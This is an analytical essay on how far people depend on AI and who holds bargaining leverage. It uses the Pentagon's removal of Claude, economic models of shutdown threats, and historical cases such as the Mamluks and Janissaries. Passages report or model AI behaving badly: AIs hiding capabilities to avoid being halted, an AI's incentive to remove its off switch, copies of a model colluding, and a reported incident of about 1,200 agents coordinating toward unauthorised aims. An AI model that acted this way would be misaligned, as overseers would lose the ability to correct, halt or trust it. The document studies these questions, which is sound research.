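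Policy mattered too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecasters had been right but stressed that their models assume people still face higher prices and so have a reason to use less. A government could have weakened that incentive by holding gas prices down for everyone. Policy would also matter after a partial AI cutoff. Rationing by price would give the remaining capacity to whoever paid most, but a hospital might be outbid, so a government would probably have to reserve some capacity for essential services.

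Fear of losing Russian gas influenced German policy before Russia cut off the supply. The government kept importing, and many observers thought it took a softer line on sanctions and support for Ukraine. Moll and colleagues conclude that its leaders probably overestimated how much Germany depended on Russia. If so, their mistake gave Russia extra leverage. An AI company has the same advantage if its customers believe they could never manage without it, whether or not they are right. A regulator should find out who paid for any estimate of what a shutdown would cost, and get a second estimate from somebody with less at stake.

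Germany's loss of Russian gas is a better guide to losing one AI company than to losing all AI. Other countries sold gas that did the same job, just as rival developers sell models that do similar work. If every AI stopped, there would be no other seller. Germany could also fill its gas stores before the winter, but services such as customer support and medical advice can't be stockpiled.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

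The Pentagon has carried out the most revealing removal so far of an AI in daily use, Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks. Staff used it to analyse intelligence and help plan operations, and programmers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to write software.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that in late February 2026 President Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors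 from using Claude after the six months. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation two days later.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. Dealing with the other software that staff had built around Claude was harder, because engineers had to disconnect each piece separately. Any new model also needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

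Users had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This is a switching cost, even though it doesn't appear on an invoice.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to the same report, which Air Force Times published, Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform it supplies to the military, and would have to rebuild those parts.

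Many users did not want to switch. Some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to set up automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Delay made some sense for individual offices, since they would have wasted any money spent on switching if the two sides settled. Other staff complied because they feared for their careers, and some went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

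By 10 September the six months were over, but the move was unfinished. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

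Anthropic had challenged the designation in court. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI supplied the replacements.

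The removal took about seven months from the March order, longer than Hegseth had allowed but much shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders thought certification could take. As in Germany, people close to the work seem to have overestimated how long adaptation would take, or at least how long it would take once their superiors insisted on it.

It is harder to say what the Pentagon lost by the change. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the result favourably. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison reflects the Pentagon's software as much as the models, because the official complained that the department's general AI platform could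 not run agents or work inside an email inbox.

The Pentagon also had AI throughout the changeover. Reuters reported in March that the military was still using Claude after the blacklisting. A phased replacement like this mostly incurs switching costs. A sudden cutoff, like Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, leaves customers with only the fallbacks they already have. If the Pentagon had lost Claude in one evening in March, far more of its staff might have had to work in Excel instead.

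Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said its new policy was to use several. Using several protects the Pentagon if one supplier fails or falls out with the government, but not if an order or a technical fault stops every advanced model at once. The Pentagon's switch from one AI supplier to three others doesn't show that it could do the same work without AI.

### How much the economy depends on AI now

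Public arguments about dependence on AI often confuse the work AI does with the money companies spend building it. A shutdown would stop the work immediately, whereas spending on data centers could collapse without a shutdown if investors lost confidence.

Dependence on AI still looks limited when measured by the share of businesses that use it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 Fortune article. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures don't measure how much each firm relies on AI, so a shop that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a software company whose programmers use AI all day.

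Productivity gains come closer to what an assessor needs because they measure the difference between what people produce with AI and what they would produce without it. That difference roughly corresponds to the formula's value per year multiplied by the share that the fallback can't do. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". If he is right, losing AI today would cost the American economy as a whole fairly little once people had gone back to older methods. The first weeks would be worse, and some firms would suffer much more than average.

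Investment is a larger worry for now. Furman estimates that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The first figure is small partly because most of the money is spent on imports.

Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a stronger warning in November 2026, saying that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that trouble there could threaten financial stability. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that she was talking about circular financing, in which a few large technology companies fund one another's purchases. This makes it hard to tell how much demand comes from outside customers. The IMF puts the sums involved at over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

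Finance experts disagree about how far the danger extends. On a panel for Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Loretta Mester pointed to big cloud companies' growing debts and to suppliers that fund their own customers. Jonathan Parker replied in effect that loans from chip makers to chip buyers keep more of the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was unsure, but noted that Nvidia's lending to customers was small compared with the cash it brings in.

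If the AI were switched off, GDP might fall by less than companies now spend on data centers. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, criticises people who subtract data center construction from recent growth and treat the remainder as what would have happened without it, because builders, electricians and investors would have done something else. His objection is strongest over several years. In the first few months after a sudden stop, many of those people might have no other work, and lenders would still want their money back.

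A shutdown could set off a slump in share prices if it convinced investors that governments would switch off other products too. An assessor who thinks this likely should estimate the financial damage separately from the lost work. Adding the fall in share prices to the lost output would count some of the same loss twice, because share prices already include the profits investors expect from future work. Defaults on data center loans are a further cost if they make banks stop lending to healthy businesses. They would also bring demands for government rescues like those banks have received.

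## Working out who has the stronger bargaining position

The cost of a shutdown shows how much people depend on an AI. To predict who would win a dispute, an assessor also needs to know how much the AI, or the company that supplies it, depends on people. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) gave a rule for comparing the two: A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

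B depends more on A the more it wants what A provides, and less the easier it is to get the same thing elsewhere. Calling a company powerful therefore means little without saying over whom. A cloud company may be able to dictate terms to a small AI developer that uses no other provider, but have little power over a large developer that could quickly move its work to a competitor.

Two parties can also depend heavily on each other. Emerson points out that even when they depend on each other equally, each can still get the other to do a great deal. Whichever depends less has the advantage. If a country and its AI supplier come to rely on each other more, a break between them will hurt both more, but neither necessarily gains an advantage over the other.

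Emerson lists four changes that help a weaker party. It can want less of what the stronger party offers, find another source, make the stronger party want more of what the weaker party offers, or reduce the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining forces with others in the same position. The Pentagon found other sources when it moved its work from Claude to three rival suppliers. Data center owners would be joining forces, as workers do in a trade union, if they all refused to run the same AI.

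### What a data center owner can bargain for

Legal ownership gives an owner less bargaining power than it seems to if they can't use the property without somebody else. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership of an asset as the right to keep others from using it. They illustrate the value of this right with a yacht, a skipper, a chef and a tycoon. The chef can learn to cook meals worth 240 to the tycoon, who is the only possible customer. Anyone could replace the skipper.

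If the skipper owns the yacht, the meals require all three to agree, so an equal split gives each 80. If the tycoon owns it, the other two don't need the skipper and get 120 each. Owning the yacht is therefore worth 80 to the skipper, who would otherwise get nothing. But even when the skipper owns it, the chef and the tycoon get two-thirds of the money without owning anything, because the skipper needs them both.

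Suppose a data center earns its owner 100 a year running a particular AI and 20 a year running a fallback. In economics, a party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if bargaining fails. The owner's is 20, and the AI supplier's is 0 if it has nowhere else to run the AI. A deal creates an extra 80. If they split that equally, the owner gets 20 + 40 = 60 and the supplier gets 40.

| Owner's income without a deal | Supplier's income without a deal | Owner gets | Supplier gets |
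|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

The owner has the same building and the same legal rights in every row. With a fallback worth 90, the owner gets 95 and the supplier 5, although the owner never uses the fallback. The owner could justify paying up to 35 a year to have that better fallback ready. In the last row, the supplier could earn 30 in another data center, which cuts the owner's income to 45.

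"Supplier" here means the company that sells the AI's work. If an AI had its own goals and could withhold its work, the AI would be the supplier instead, but the arithmetic would be the same.

### When a threat to switch an AI off is credible

A threat gives people leverage only if the other side expects them to carry it out. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) uses a simple game to show when the other side would expect this. A very capable AI wants zinc that people own and doesn't care about their welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing or punish it at some loss to themselves, perhaps by limiting its electricity.

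Being punished for stealing the zinc would leave the AI worse off than buying it, so the AI buys it if it expects punishment. But after a theft, people will punish the AI only if doing so hurts them less than letting it keep the zinc. If punishment would hurt them more, the AI can steal safely, even though people have the means to stop it.

The same reasoning gives a test for a shutdown threat. It is credible if:

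harm the shutdown is expected to prevent > cost to those who carry it out

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of doing damage worth 20% of a year's GDP. The expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability, is 2% of GDP. In the previous section's illustration, withdrawing one company's models cost 0.4% of GDP and stopping all AI cost 9%. A government would have good reason to withdraw the company's models if that would remove the danger. It would not stop all AI unless the possible damage exceeded 90% of GDP or the probability was much higher.

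This comparison should count only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. A shutdown prevents less harm if copies of the AI would keep running abroad. The threat's credibility also depends on who would bear the losses. A data center owner would lose revenue to protect mostly strangers, so the owner's threat is less believable than a government's. A hostile foreign state might lose almost nothing by sabotaging the same data center.

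The test leaves room for an AI, or its owner, to do any harm that hurts people less than a shutdown would. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too great a burden. Milder measures, such as blocking one task or limiting use, reduce this room because they cause little enough disruption to be justified against smaller harms. A regulator who can only order a complete shutdown has little leverage over a company that causes moderate harm. But if the regulator will face the same company again, it may carry out a threat even when the immediate harm outweighs the benefit, so that the company believes the next threat.

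### Mohseni's model of people and AI

Mohseni combines dependence and threats in one model. He asks when people could be better off than they were before AI even if the AI did not care about them at all. In the model, people and the AI population divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s·x)

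The letter s stands for how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, for instance by inventing better crops, so people can reach the same payoff with a smaller share of the resources, 1/s. If AI raises s to 5, they need only 0.2 of the resources to be as well off as before.

The AI's output depends on whether people get enough to keep doing what it needs from them:

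AI output = κ(1 − x) if x is at least the upkeep share
AI output = κθ(1 − x) if x is smaller

Here κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much it produces from each unit of resources. The upkeep share is the minimum that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it loses no output by doing without people.

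The results below assume the AI's alignment (α in the first section) is 0, so the AI gives people resources only when it gains by doing so.

Each side also has a *cost of conflict*, the loss it suffers if bargaining fails and the other side acts against it. This is δ for people, a fraction of their pre-AI payoff, and γ for the AI, a fraction of its potential output (what it would produce with all the resources and full human help).

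Suppose for now that people can't impose any cost, so γ = 0. If bargaining fails, the AI takes all the resources, works alone and produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that covers their upkeep, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore prefers a deal as long as 1 − x is greater than θ, which means that it will never give people more than 1 − θ. People need at least 1/s to match their old standard of living, and the AI needs them to have at least the upkeep share. A deal can leave both sides better off only if:

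independence < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and the upkeep share)

Take s = 5 and an upkeep share of 0.1. The larger of 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8.

| Independence (θ) | Most the AI would give people | Human payoff at that share, relative to before AI | Cost people must be able to impose (γ) to stay above the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 157% | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 145% | None |
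| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | More than 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 62% | More than 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | More than 0.2 |

The third column shows the best offer the AI would make. If people refuse it, they get their pre-AI payoff minus their losses from conflict. At full independence, a self-interested AI with nothing to fear would offer them nothing, so they would have to live on that reduced payoff.

The threshold doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ, because κ multiplies its output with or without a deal. A far more capable AI that still needs people for half its output would give up as much as half the resources to keep their help. An assessor should therefore ask how much an AI can do without people, which its test scores may not show.

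Making people more productive raises the threshold, but only up to a point. If s were 20, people would need 0.05 of the resources to match their old standard of living. The upkeep share of 0.1 would then be larger, so the threshold would be 0.9.

The last column of the table adds threats. If people can inflict a loss γ, measured as a share of the AI's potential output, the most the AI will give them rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. At full independence, that maximum is just γ, so γ must exceed 0.2. Suppose people could destroy 30 units of output. If the AI's potential output is 100, γ is 0.3, which is enough. If its potential output grows to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 0.03.

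Once people have lost both kinds of leverage, only alignment can keep them above their pre-AI level. With s = 5 and full independence, the required α is at least 0.76 when κ is 10, and at least 0.997 when κ is 1,000. Only the trend is informative, because the exact figures depend on how the two payoffs are measured. The trend also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that more capability keeps making extra resources more valuable to it; if its goals could be satisfied, it would not need to be almost perfectly aligned.

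Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people's ability to hurt it does not grow as fast. A later section covers evidence on independence.

### Why people can lose out while the AI still needs them

Below the threshold, a deal that leaves people better off than before AI is possible, but they may not get it. The outcome also depends on what Mohseni calls bargaining power, p, a number between 0 and 1 that covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make firm commitments. He assumes that the two sides settle on the share that maximises:

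(human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p

Each "gain" is measured from that side's disagreement point. The equal split in the data center example corresponds to p = ½.

As p approaches 1, the AI gives people only enough to keep them working or enough to stop them walking away, whichever is more. In the worked example, the upkeep share of 0.1 gives people a payoff of 0.39, which is 62% of what they had before AI. If a breakdown would leave them with half their pre-AI payoff, they do better by accepting the 62%. This holds even at θ = 0, when the AI can produce nothing without them.

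People can be indispensable to an AI and still end up poorer than they were before it, because a bargain only guarantees them their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. An AI can lower that point without a war by outbidding people for land and electricity, which leaves them with less to fall back on if they refuse its terms. If they would lose only 10% of their pre-AI payoff when bargaining broke down, the AI would have to give them at least 90% of it. Protecting what people would have without a deal therefore improves the deal they can get.

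Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that kept people above their pre-AI level was possible in 62% of them, but without any alignment, people got such a deal in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. The percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose and are not probabilities.

### Who has the leverage that "people" have

So far, humanity has been a single party in the model, but an AI that depends on people depends on some of them much more than others. As explained in the first section, suppliers who compete to sell the same input undercut one another, so whoever controls a chokepoint has the leverage.

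In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI needs. The elite stays above its pre-AI level until independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI has no alignment. Everyone else needs an AI with an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5.

That gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population have less bargaining power than the elite and lose more from conflict. When he sets both quantities equal to the elite's, they also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumption about bargaining power is easy to defend, because an AI that needs the elite's chips can't get them elsewhere, whereas one ordinary worker can often replace another. But a union or a government can change that by bargaining for many people at once, which is Emerson's fourth remedy.

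A company's promise that "humans remain in control" could be true and still be of little use to most people. If three executives can shut down an AI, the public's protection depends on what those executives want. A regulator should ask who must agree to a shutdown, and whether anyone who would suffer if the AI kept running can demand one.

### Why the weaker side may want to stop early

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to AI with roughly human-level power. War destroys things, so there is normally some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides are fighting over 100 units, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 units by fighting whether or not it wins. Each expects to end up with 40 units if they fight, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than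 40. Even so, a party that expects to lose power has a reason to act while it still can.

Now suppose that one side's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. The weaker side will then expect 10 − 10 = 0 from a war, and the stronger side can demand nearly everything. The stronger side might promise today to keep to an even split, but nothing would hold it to that. So the weaker side may decide to fight now, while it can still expect 40. Both would have done better with a promise that the stronger side could not break.

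Peace can also fail because the two sides disagree about their strength. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

Mohseni describes a less violent version, in which people stop developing more capable and independent AI and keep their current deal if they expect the next one to be worse. Halting can be wasteful, since the more capable AI might have produced enough to make both sides better off.

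A moderately aligned AI can make a wasteful halt more likely. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt wastefully in 65% of the future situations he tried when the AI's degree of alignment, α, is 0, and in 86% when α is 0.8. The more aligned AI gives people a better deal to start with, so they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995.

People also have to recognise when to stop an AI. If they would halt any AI that proved highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that this applies to both aligned and misaligned AIs, provided that the AI loses little by hiding its abilities and testers often miss it. An AI that hides its abilities is therefore not necessarily hostile, but a regulator who waits for clear test results may wait too long.

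Stopping the AI early would do less economic damage because the economy depends on it less, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then. A government may be unable to justify a halt until the evidence is clearer, and by then the damage may be too great to accept.

### Why a powerful AI might trade instead of taking

Several authors think that self-interest or law could protect people even from an AI that doesn't share their goals. Thompson makes the economic case. He assumes an AI too powerful for any government to punish and identifies three things that might still restrain it.

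The first is competition. If several AIs rule different areas and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will drive away the people who produce what it wants, so it does better by taking less, as a local ruler might.

Patience can have a similar effect on an AI without rivals. Suppose it could seize 100 units of zinc this year but only 20 in each later year, because people would have little reason to produce more. Or it could take 60 every year and leave people enough to keep producing. It chooses the 60 a year if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan, though that is less obvious for a model whose developer plans to replace it in six months.

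Finally, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay in advance. This only works if enough people refuse together. Some might keep producing to earn more, and a powerful AI might force people to work. Thompson argues that even if a patient AI enslaved its workers, it would keep them healthy and productive.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein put more weight on law in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They begin with a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

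Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that could enforce a contract for its wages would lose future income if it attacked people, and people would lose its work if they attacked it. Repeated trade could then be worth more to both sides than a single victory. But Mohseni notes that their argument doesn't cover AIs so capable that they might have no use for people.

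Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the halting paper) has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that even a very capable AI could usually get what it wants lawfully. It could sell its work and buy what it needs, whereas an attempt to seize power might fail and bring punishment. Other AIs would also have a stake in stable property rights, because each will become obsolete one day and so has reason to oppose a precedent for robbing the obsolete. People could live on what they own.

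These arguments are strongest while AI still gains a lot from human work, and Mohseni agrees that both sides can benefit from trade during that time. Thompson assumes that people will keep a comparative advantage, meaning that even an AI better at everything would leave some jobs to people and spend its time on more valuable work. Mohseni replies that this shows only that independence is below 1. In the worked example, people who add 5% to the AI's output have something to sell, but they need 20% of the resources to live as well as before.

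Law also needs someone to enforce it. Mohseni argues that if people can no longer do so, enforcement falls to another AI or to some constraint built into the AI itself. Either way, people are relying on alignment again. Barnett's point about obsolescence partly answers this, since AIs might protect everyone's property to protect their own, but they might instead write rules that protect only AIs.

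Mohseni concedes to Barnett that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people have nothing to fear from a breakdown in bargaining, because they would keep their pre-AI standard of living. How likely this is depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants to complete a fixed list of tasks may eventually have enough resources, but one that wants as much computing power as possible could always use more land and electricity.

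Limited goals would not remove every conflict if people value being able to correct the AI or switch it off. An AI with any goal loses something when people interrupt it. Mohseni finds that the more effective people's corrections are, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept being corrected. A more effective off switch therefore gives an AI that doesn't care about people a stronger reason to remove the switch.

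| What divides them | Answer that favours trade | Answer that favours Mohseni's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Does human work stay valuable to AI? | Yes, enough to pay for a good life | It falls below what people need |
| Can an AI have enough? | Yes, or it can get more without taking from people | No, and it wants what people use |
| Who enforces the rules on a very powerful AI? | Other AIs, for their own protection | Nobody whom people can rely on |
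| What counts as a good result? | People avoid catastrophe | People live at least as well as before AI |

The last row explains much of the apparent disagreement between Thompson and Mohseni. Thompson's patient AI taxes people heavily and never pays them, so people could survive and still be far worse off than before. An assessor has to decide which standard to apply before citing either author.

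### Whether many AIs would bargain as one

Competition among AIs could help people as competition among employers helps workers. Mohseni shows that if several AIs bid for human help, they will offer up to its full value, which is 1 − θ, where θ is the AIs' independence from that help. At an independence of 0.5, people could get half of all resources. At 0.9, they would get 0.1, which is only half of what they need in the worked example. Competition can't keep the value of human help high once AIs have little use for it.

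The bidding also depends on the AIs not acting together. If the rival rulers in Thompson's market collude, people face a monopolist. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

Goldstein argues that AIs would not need a government to act collectively. They might begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for shared projects and later protect one another from attack. A group of identical agents could also act together without these institutions.

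There is now some evidence that copies can do this. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents shared information and divided up work towards aims that nobody had authorised. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. Their coordination was imperfect and sometimes broke down into conflict.

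Most of these agents were probably copies of the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that a second model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also had similar tasks and a common obstacle, so helping the group often helped each of them. Rival companies' AIs, competing for the same customers, would have less reason to cooperate. The incident did not test whether rivals' AIs would cooperate, or whether any group of AIs would hold out together for better terms from people.

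Competition can hurt people too. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. In Mohseni's model, selfish variants spread unless sanctions take at least as much from them, on average, as the others give away. If well-behaved AIs leave people 20% of the resources, and monitors confiscate half of what each selfish variant they catch has, they must catch at least 40% of selfish variants to stop the spread. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, selfish variants also weaken the monitoring as they spread. Suppose monitors would catch 80% if they were all honest. Selfish variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more than half.

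The number of AI products on the market is a poor measure of how many independent bargainers there are. Ten companies that sell services built on the same model all depend on one supplier, and a thousand copies of that model might act as one party in a dispute. A rival model from another developer, running on separate machines, is a much better reason to expect competition.

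## Checking the reasoning against indispensable groups in history

The bargaining models suggest that people can need a group badly and still give it very little, and history offers a rough check on this. The German sociologist Max Weber made the most direct argument in *Economy and Society* (Weber, 1968), first published in German shortly after his death in 1920. Some socialists of his time held that how much the economy needed workers determined how much political power they had. Weber replied that, if so, slaves should have held power wherever they did the work and free people shunned it as degrading.

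They held no such power, so being needed can't be enough by itself. But it may still matter a great deal to a group that also has some other advantage.

Weber thought government officials had such an advantage because they know more than the people they serve. He called the political master "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is an absolute monarch, a parliament or an elected president. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. A plantation owner could easily see how much cotton a worker had picked, but a minister may need the officials' help even to find out whether they have obeyed.

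This power doesn't always belong to the officials. Weber pointed out that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of the top. An occupying army needs to replace only the most senior people, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him kept working much as before. An individual official can't stop the bureaucracy and has little to gain by trying.

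AI that did most of a government's paperwork could fit either description. If it served whoever gave it instructions, that person would gain power from the government's dependence on it. If its supervisors could no longer check its work, some of the power would pass to the AI, or to whoever had shaped its behaviour. An assessor should therefore find out what the supervisors could still check without the AI's help.

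### Slave soldiers who took over Egypt

Weber had slave labourers in mind. Slave soldiers sometimes did far better, and the Mamluks of Egypt did best of all.

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from outside their lands, many of them Turks from the steppe, and trained them for ten to fifteen years as cavalrymen. The boys converted to Islam, and they gained their freedom when they finished training. Rulers valued them because they had no family or tribe nearby to compete for their loyalty. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, distrusted his relatives. He bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile.

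The sultan had very strong formal control over the Mamluks, since he had bought, trained and paid them. Land granted to a Mamluk went back to the state when he died, and his sons, who were born free Muslims, could not normally become Mamluks. These rules kept any one family from building up power over generations, but they did nothing to stop the Mamluks from acting together.

Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusade led by Louis IX of France was advancing on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and ran the state with the help of his commanders. The Mamluks played the leading part in defeating the crusaders, whose king was captured. Al-Salih's son Turanshah, who had come to take the throne during the crusade, threatened to remove senior Mamluks. They killed him on 2 May 1250.

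No other force in Egypt could punish the Mamluks, and the crusade had just shown how badly the country needed them. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then one of their own commanders, and for a while kept a child from the old dynasty as nominal sultan. Their loyalty to the man who bought them did not pass to his heir, whereas Weber's officials would have served the son as they had served the father. A company that buys an AI developer might ask whether the AI's good behaviour depends on who is in charge.

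The Mamluks then took over buying and training new Mamluks. The old rule excluding their sons, which they sometimes broke, now helped keep power among men whom other Mamluks had trained. They ruled for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. Individual rulers were much less secure. The 47 sultans reigned for an average of 5.7 years each.

The Mamluks controlled their own recruitment, but they still needed merchants to bring them boys from abroad and peasants to grow their food. No merchant or peasant could withhold these things from all the Mamluks at once, so this dependence gave Egyptians little leverage.

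### The Janissaries and the army that replaced them

The Janissaries began as the Ottoman sultan's elite infantry. At first, the state recruited most of them by taking boys from Christian families. It had abandoned this system by the early 1700s, and by 1800 many Janissaries were townsmen with other jobs. People traded Janissary pay tickets as an investment, and one person could hold several.

The corps had become expensive and not very useful. In 1811 the state was paying 114,497 people as Janissaries. Twenty years earlier, it had wanted 30,000 men from its salaried troops for a war with Russia, but the Janissaries said only 6,000 could go. The sultan later received a report that no more than 1,000 would reach the front.

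They were still very powerful, because they had weapons, lived close to the palace and had allies among Istanbul's artisans, shopkeepers and lower clergy. In 1807 they helped depose Sultan Selim III, who had built a separate army on European lines. In November 1808 they rebelled against a similar project under the new sultan, Mahmud II, and killed his chief minister. Mahmud fought back with several thousand troops and the guns of his fleet. Between 4,000 and 5,000 rebels died, compared with at most 600 of his new soldiers, but he still had to abandon the project.

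Mahmud spent the next 18 years strengthening his position. The artillery had sided with the Janissaries in 1808, so he enlarged it and paid it better. He promoted loyal commanders and won over senior clergy. He also gave way when he was not ready for a fight. In 1815, for example, Janissary officers killed the commander he had told to discipline them, and he let it pass. Historians disagree about whether he had planned to destroy the corps since 1808 or only decided to do so in the 1820s.

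In May 1826 the sultan ordered each of the 51 Janissary companies in the capital to provide 150 men for a new force with modern training. About 140 Janissary officers signed the agreement. The recruits began to drill on 12 June, and two days later the corps revolted. This time the artillery refused to join. More than 10,000 men fought for the sultan, probably against about 3,000 Janissaries. His gunners broke through the gate of the barracks and set the buildings on fire. According to one Ottoman account, the fighting lasted 41 minutes. The British ambassador estimated that the government then executed some 6,000 people.

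Mahmud needed far longer to build a good army than to destroy the old one. In 1829 a Russian army captured Edirne, about 240 kilometres from Istanbul. Three years later the army of Egypt's rebellious governor routed Mahmud's forces near Konya. He had no substantial force left to defend his capital, so he accepted some 14,000 Russian troops. The Janissaries might well have done no better. Sunar describes how Mahmud still feared a Janissary conspiracy long after most of the corps was gone.

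For nearly twenty years, the Janissaries kept their position by blocking any replacement. They lost it when the sultan had enough other soldiers to survive their revolt. A regulator that lets a dominant AI supplier veto public funding for a rival gives that supplier the same protection from replacement that the Janissaries had in 1808.

### Enslaved workers in the American South

People enslaved in the United States suffered a great wrong, and this section compares AI with them only in bargaining position. In 1860 they numbered 3,953,740, according to W. E. B. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). They grew most of the cotton that made up 61% of the value of the country's exports, according to Sven Beckert's *Empire of Cotton*.

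White Southerners knew how much they depended on this labour, but saw this dependence as a strength. Du Bois quotes an Alabama newspaper from 1861 whose editor assumed that enslaved people would stay and keep the farms running, and boasted that the South could therefore send 600,000 white men to war.

An owner who lost one worker could buy another, so enslaved people were indispensable as a group but replaceable as individuals. To use their importance, they would have had to act together and refuse to work. Nine-tenths of them could not read or write, and most lived on isolated plantations. Anyone who refused alone faced violence, and the law required even free states to return people who escaped. Their owners had given them a terrible disagreement point, which is the bargaining term for what a party gets if there is no agreement.

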